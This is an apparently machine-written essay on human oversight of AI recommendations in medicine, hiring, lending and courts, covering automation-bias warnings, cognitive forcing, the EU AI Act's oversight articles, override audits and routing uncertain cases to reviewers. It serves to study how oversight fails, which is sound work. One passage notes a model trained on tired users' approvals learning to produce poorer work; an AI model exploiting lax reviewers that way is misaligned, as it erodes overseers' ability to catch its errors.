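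A signal like this could do more than a notice because it marks the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the signal turns red for 8 of those 10 and for 9 of the 90 right ones. A recommendation marked red then has nearly an even chance of being wrong, while only 2 of the other 83 are wrong. A physician can spend her time on the 17 red cases instead of spreading it over all 100.

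All this depends on whether the signal turns red for the recommendations that are wrong. Suppose the models that rate the recommendations tend to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them, and the signal turns red for only 2 of the 10 wrong ones. The physician then faces 8 wrong recommendations among the 89 without a red signal, a risk of 9%. That is almost the same as before, and she may now check these cases less carefully because they aren't red.

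Planted errors are an easy test of such a system because researchers insert them into otherwise sound answers, where another model has a fair chance of noticing that something doesn't fit. A mistake that a model makes by itself may come from a gap in medical writing that all the models have read, so the other models may miss it too. A stricter trial would use ChatGPT's real mistakes, as Puppart and Aru did with their puzzles.

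The trial also can't separate the effects of the stated accuracy and the coloured signals, because physicians in the treatment group get both. The stated accuracy comes from standard datasets, but half of the recommendations in the trial are wrong. If the stated figure is well above 50%, a physician who took it literally would trust the trial's recommendations too much.

### Recording one's own view first

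A reviewer can also give herself a warning by answering before she sees the AI's answer. If the two differ, she knows that at least one of them is wrong. Answering first should also reduce deference to the AI. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect appeared in both physicians and lay people, and was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

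The best-known positive result for cognitive forcing is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who reported that it can reduce over-reliance on AI. Puppart and Aru note that this research linked over-reliance to fast thinking. Their own study gives that link some support, because students who took longer to decide accepted fewer of ChatGPT's wrong answers, but these students also rejected more of its correct ones. Taking longer seems to have made them less willing to accept advice in general, which would help only if the adviser is poor.

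In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a much less encouraging experiment, "Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics". According to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and then to 0%. In the last block, they also mismatched what the physicians heard and saw.

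The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) said without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so.

Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's. This did not improve their performance. In the final block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

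That last result is surprising, because cognitive forcing should help most in a block where the AI is always wrong. With *q* at zero, the formula reduces to (1 − *a*)*h*, so anything that lowers deference should raise accuracy. Either recording their own view didn't make these physicians defer less, or their own views were worse. Their views may have been worse because the sounds and images didn't match, and a physician who recorded her view early may have stuck with a misleading first impression. With so few participants, chance may also account for part of the difference.

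If the AI was wrong every time and the physicians were right 58% of the time overall, they must have rejected its advice in at least 58% of cases, so they were far from following it blindly. How much the AI reduced their accuracy depends on how well they would have classified the same mismatched material without it. Neely notes that this was a laboratory test of a single skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that most real failures are less abrupt.

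The field experiment in Ghana gives another reason for caution, because safeguards that reduce deference also reduce accuracy when *q* is higher than *h*. The graders entered their own marks before they saw GPT-4's, which is a form of cognitive forcing. They usually overrode GPT-4, although its marks were probably more accurate.

Recording first answers lets an organisation count how often reviewers disagree with the AI, a benefit that the physicians' results don't show. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they will disagree on 30% of cases. If its accuracy falls to 60%, they will disagree on 45%, and at 50%, on half. One physician could easily miss this change, but software that tracked thousands of first answers would detect it quickly, without knowing which answers were correct.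 Neely reports that the researchers who ran the experiment also favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns that no single reviewer can.

### Conditions for a useful warning

The trials differ in too many ways for any comparison between them to isolate one cause, but the clearest difference is whether people could recognise an error once they looked for it. Vicente and Matute's participants had a simple rule and could apply it almost perfectly. The Estonian students mostly couldn't solve the puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong, so even when they suspected an error, they could do little better than guess. A hospital considering a warning should therefore first find out how accurate its staff are without the AI, particularly on the cases where the AI fails.

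Specific warnings also have an advantage over general ones because they give people a reason to treat some answers differently from others. Examples are a notice that a model does worse on unusual data and a signal beside one recommendation. Vicente and Matute's general warning worked, but the errors in their task were visible. Where errors are hard to see, a general warning can only make people accept fewer recommendations overall, including correct ones.

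Timing may also matter, although none of these trials tested it properly. Vicente and Matute's online participants read the warning just before a task that took about 14 minutes. An employee who sees the same sentence every morning for a year may stop noticing it. The reminders that Hube and others gave to annotators, which did reduce bias, appeared throughout the work.

Motivation alone doesn't seem to be enough. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that the researchers chose because it was usually wrong on the questions they asked. People without AI got 27% of the answers right, and people with it got 9%. Paying people with AI for accuracy raised their score only to 16%. It also raised how often they admitted that they didn't know, from 3% to 8%, but people without AI admitted it 44% of the time. Most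 of the paid participants still didn't ignore the model, although they would have done better if they had.

### Accuracy and disparity

Nearly all of these trials measured accuracy, and a safeguard that improves accuracy can still leave a disparity unchanged or increase it. The earlier formula also works for gaps between groups. If a reviewer defers to the AI equally often for men and women, then

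final gap = (1 − *a*) × reviewer's own gap + *a* × AI's gap

Suppose a recruiter working alone would favour men by 15 percentage points, while the AI favours them by 5. If she takes the AI's side in 60% of disagreements, the final gap is 9 points. If a notice that the AI may be biased lowers that share to 30%, the gap rises to 12 points. The notice would be true and her response sensible, but she would be relying more on her own judgement, which is more biased than the AI's. If instead the AI favoured men by 15 points and she favoured them by 5, the same notice would reduce the final gap from 11 points to 8.

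A warning that the AI is biased could also change how often a reviewer defers to it for each group. The warning gives her a respectable reason to override the AI, and she may remember that reason mainly when she dislikes the result, which would be a form of selective adherence. This is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require a trial that compares overrides by group with and without the warning. The Joint Research Centre experiment measured disparities, but it warned everyone who used its biased AI.

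Neely suggests planting known errors in reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. An employer could adapt this to test for disparity by planting pairs of errors that differ only in the group concerned, such as the same wrongly rejected application under a man's name and a woman's. The employer would have to correct the planted cases before they affected anybody.

Such a test needs many cases. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Even with 100 planted errors per group and a catch rate near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 14 percentage points. A large employer could get enough cases by pooling results from many reviewers, but a small one would detect only a severe disparity.

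## Laws and guidelines that rely on users' awareness

The EU AI Act requires companies to make it possible for reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how often reviewers may accept a wrong recommendation. An employer can learn how often they do so by planting errors in their work.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. For a recruitment tool, these are usually the software company and the employer. The human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and the courts.

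The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The provider must also, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable them to "remain aware" that they may accept the output automatically or trust it too much.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

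One rule in Article 14 doesn't depend on users' awareness. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. Both would confirm only 4% if their mistakes were independent, but the figure could be close to 20% if they were misled by the same photographs. The rule has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can treat the second check as disproportionate.

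### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. It names only automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and they found no explanation for this choice in the Act's legislative history. A reminder about automation bias wouldn't help a recruiter notice that she overrides the model mainly to reject older applicants, because she isn't relying on it too much. The Act partly addresses such cases, since its general aim for oversight includes protecting fundamental rights, but awareness of automation bias is the only remedy it prescribes for a bias in the overseer.

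The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider can change the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles, how tired she gets and whether anyone holds her responsible for mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers must address automation bias too, because the "training" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14. This reading is plausible, but no court has tested it because the duties don't apply yet. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, also criticise the division of duties and the lack of rules for oversight by organisations.

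Article 14 requires effective oversight, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice on the screen shouldn't count if it changes nothing. Providers may still decide that a notice is enough, but the trials of warnings support Laux and Ruschemeier. Even physicians with twenty hours of training were less accurate when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

An authority would still have to prove that a provider or deployer had failed. Awareness is a state of mind and is hard to infer from one bad decision, because a reviewer who accepted a wrong recommendation may have checked it carefully and made an honest mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information reviewers received and the time they spent on each decision. If a reviewer approved sixty rejections in ten minutes, the records would show that she had hurried but not that she was unaware of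 the danger, since she may have known about it and had no time to do better.

It can also be unclear what the right decision was. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and others, a provider promises that its system will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system recommends three women and four men. The rates are 0.30 and 0.40, and

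0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

so the list falls short of the provider's own standard. But the shortfall comes down to one person. If the system had drawn seven names from a hat, women would have missed the threshold half the time, because with seven places one sex always gets at least four. The same rates among 1,000 women and 1,000 men would be very hard to explain by chance, although the groups might still differ in their qualifications.

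The overseer isn't bound by the 80% figure either. EU non-discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio, so a court might find the list fair. If she accepts the list, she may have done her job under the law, even though she seems to have relied too much on the system by the provider's standard.

This objection, that there is no right answer to check against, is strongest for single decisions about fairness. In medicine, a later test often settles the diagnosis, and an employer can measure over-reliance by planting cases whose answers it knows. The lack of a right answer in some cases is therefore a reason to test oversight beforehand on cases that have one, rather than wait for a lawsuit.

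Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that the duty could make reviewers trust AI systems too little. A provider that fears a fine for over-reliance has a reason to express doubt about every output. Reviewers would then reject more good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people being judged, while the provider would look compliant. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they would rather tolerate some human error than let machines take over decisions. That preference is defensible, but human errors would still harm applicants who are wrongly rejected.

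EU data protection law uses a different test. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the Court of Justice asked whether the final decision had depended decisively on the score, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's awareness duty and still have made an automated decision under data protection law. The data protection test is closer to what matters to the applicant, though it is also difficult to prove how much a score influenced the person deciding.

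### Deadlines, standards and guidelines

An amendment in force since July 2026 gives companies more time to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

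Technical standards will probably determine what "remain aware" means in practice. As iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains, once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that products that follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements. A draft standard on human oversight came out on 7 August 2026 for public comment until 7 October. The German edition of the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists in its contents one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. A serious testing requirement would make it much harder to comply just by issuing a notice.

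Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Companies would then have to consider other biases, and their duties would change as the evidence did. This would create uncertainty, because the research conflicts and a small company might struggle to work out what it had to do. Laux and Ruschemeier also acknowledge that industry can capture the process of writing standards. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about that process, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

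The European Commission's guidance is also incomplete. In May 2026 it published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which covers which systems the duties apply to. The Commission describes these guidelines as non-binding and plans others on the duties themselves. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the draft confirms that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk.

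Otherwise, providers might avoid the duties by adding a reviewer. But the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as certain tools that check a decision a person has already made. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias could make the human's part in such a decision largely nominal.

### Checklists, court warnings and company notices

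In 2020, before the Act, the European Commission's expert group on AI published a voluntary checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. Its questions cover whether organisations have procedures to prevent users from over-relying on a system and whether overseers have had specific training. On over-reliance, the checklist goes further than the Act's wording, since a procedure could include lighter workloads or a second opinion as well as a reminder. But an organisation can ignore the checklist without penalty, or report having a procedure that doesn't work.

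In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as the score wasn't the only basis for a sentence. It also required five written warnings with every COMPAS report, including one that some studies had questioned how the tool classified minority offenders. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites the criticism that these warnings are unlikely to make judges meaningfully sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate such tools and the score still anchors them. A judge also can't learn from the warning about minority offenders whether the score in front of her is too high, or by how much.

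AI companies use much shorter notices, which typically tell users that the system can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such notices make users responsible for nearly all the oversight but give them almost none of the means to do it. The problem is worse with agents, which perform many steps by themselves. A user has to follow plans, tool use and results that appear faster than she can read them, and after approving many requests she may stop paying attention to them. The paper also warns of a feedback loop in which a model trained on tired users' approvals may learn to produce more poor work.

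Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important points and interfaces that help users regain their understanding of what an agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and let them practise their skills. These proposals draw on decades of research on automation, but they come from a position paper that doesn't test them. The proposals would also slow down agents that employers buy for their speed. A notice costs almost nothing, and Vicente and Matute's experiments showed that it can help when errors are easy to see, so the main objection is to relying on notices alone.

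### Auditing overrides and outcomes

An employer can look for bias in what its reviewers do, whether or not they are aware of it. The basic method is to compare overrides by group, counting separately how often reviewers accept people the model rejected and how often they reject people it recommended. Sargeant and colleagues propose logs that record how uncertain the model was, whether the reviewer agreed with it, and why. They think requiring reasons is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but say researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. In Kentucky, judges could justify an override with a phrase such as "flight risk", from which an auditor can learn very little.

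The main difficulty is the amount of data required. Suppose reviewers reverse 10% of rejections in one group and 5% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an auditor needs about 430 rejected applicants from each group. An employer that rejects 100 people a year from the smaller group would need more than four years of records, so logs kept for the Act's six-month minimum would be of little use. Those logs may also omit the reviewer's final decision if she enters it in another program. The auditor also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity.

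The studies of judges and child protection workers show that researchers can find patterns in overrides this way, but not that reviewers become fairer once audited.

To judge whether the overrides were justified, an auditor also needs to know how people fared afterwards, but a bank only sees whether applicants repay if it lends to them (the selective labels problem). It could lend to a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise reject. With 5,000 rejections, that would mean 100 loans. If 15 borrowers defaulted instead of the usual 5, and each default cost €4,000, the bank would lose an extra €40,000. The estimated default rate would still have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the margin would be wider for each group separately.

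A court could assign cases to judges at random to improve its statistics, since it could hardly release dangerous defendants at random. Random assignment allowed Angelova and colleagues to compare judges' overrides with a tool's recommendations. It is cheaper and ethically easier than random release, but it works only if there are many decision-makers who vary in leniency.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

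Reviewers could also handle fewer cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a design in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Participants recruited online judged whether factual statements were true, and could look up the answers. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that each adjusted probability *x* matched how often such statements were true.

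They first measured how often 1,501 people judged statements correctly after seeing *x*, and called this share *V*(*x*). Simply following the AI is right in a share max(*x*, 1 − *x*) of cases, so the AI should decide whenever

max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added something. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. A second experiment compared several arrangements:

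| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, after seeing it | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest after seeing it | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Participants reduced its value mainly by trusting their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. A reminder not to over-rely on AI would have pushed them in the wrong direction, which illustrates the danger of a law that names only one bias.

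The improvement was small, however, and the participants weren't professionals with private knowledge of each case. The August 2026 version of the paper also estimates that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, people would get far fewer cases and the gain over letting the AI decide everything would be negligible. Accuracy would then no longer be a reason to involve people in a task like this, though there may be other reasons, such as hearing appeals.

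The design also faces legal limits in hiring and lending. EU data protection law prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects, apart from certain exceptions, so an employer couldn't simply let the AI reject applicants on its own whenever its confidence score was high.

Uncertain cases may also be more common in some groups. Sargeant and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty by its entropy:

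*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the predicted probability. Entropy is highest, at 1, when *p* is 50%, and falls to about 0.47 when *p* is 90%. A rule that sends every case above a certain entropy to a person doesn't mention race or sex, but the model may be uncertain about more members of a group if the training data contain few people from that group.

Suppose a lender's model is uncertain about 20% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, and would approve 60% of each group. Reviewers take over the uncertain cases and approve 40% of them in each group. The final approval rate is 56% in group A and 52% in group B. Sending uncertain cases to reviewers has created a 4-point gap, although neither the model nor the reviewers favoured either group.

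Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a threshold could be unlawful indirect discrimination in the United Kingdom. Indirect discrimination is unlawful there when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Applicants whom the system sends for unaided review may also wait longer, and their outcome may depend more on which officer they get. A lender would have to explain why it couldn't use a less harmful option, such as recalibrating the model or setting different thresholds for different groups.

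Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show reviewers every prediction and put a yellow flag on the uncertain ones, because this keeps everyone in the same process and doesn't discard information. But the fact-checking experiment suggests that this information may help little, since showing people the AI's uncertain predictions raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. A flag could also give a prejudiced reviewer an excuse to overrule a favourable prediction. Sargeant and colleagues recognise this danger and call for research on whether flags lead reviewers to override predictions at different rates for different groups. Their evidence on "lender overrides" comes from Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges, so it is weaker support for their claims about credit than it appears.

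### Testing before use and institutional oversight

All these designs depend on how particular people respond to a particular system, and an organisation can measure those responses before it uses the system on anyone. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers would require such expensive testing for all high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise their own bias.

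A test can avoid the second problem by counting how many wrong recommendations reviewers accept and how many right ones they reject, and checking whether either figure differs by group. None of this requires establishing what anyone was aware of. Such tests can be expensive. The first fact-checking experiment collected 45,030 judgements from members of the public, and the same number from physicians would cost far more. But Agarwal and colleagues used the first experiment to predict the accuracy of all five arrangements in their second, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. An organisation may therefore be able to test one design and calculate how others would perform. Agarwal and colleagues predicted only accuracy, so an organisation concerned about disparities would need enough cases to make separate estimates for each group.

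In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green proposes institutional oversight of algorithms used in government. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. Agencies usually adopt a system and rely on a caseworker to catch its mistakes. Green would hold the agency responsible for the whole arrangement, including the caseworker's workload and training.

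Green's procedure would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, and public bodies would need staff who can judge the evidence. A democratic vote also doesn't guarantee fairness to a minority. No trial has compared agencies that follow the procedure with agencies that don't, so the case for it is based mostly on the poor record of the alternative.

British law already imposes a similar duty on public authorities, which must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty in its use of facial recognition. As Sargeant and colleagues explain, nobody had to prove that the software was biased, because the force had failed to take reasonable steps to find out. A court can establish that failure from an organisation's records much more easily than it can establish what a reviewer was aware of. However,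 private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate in advance.
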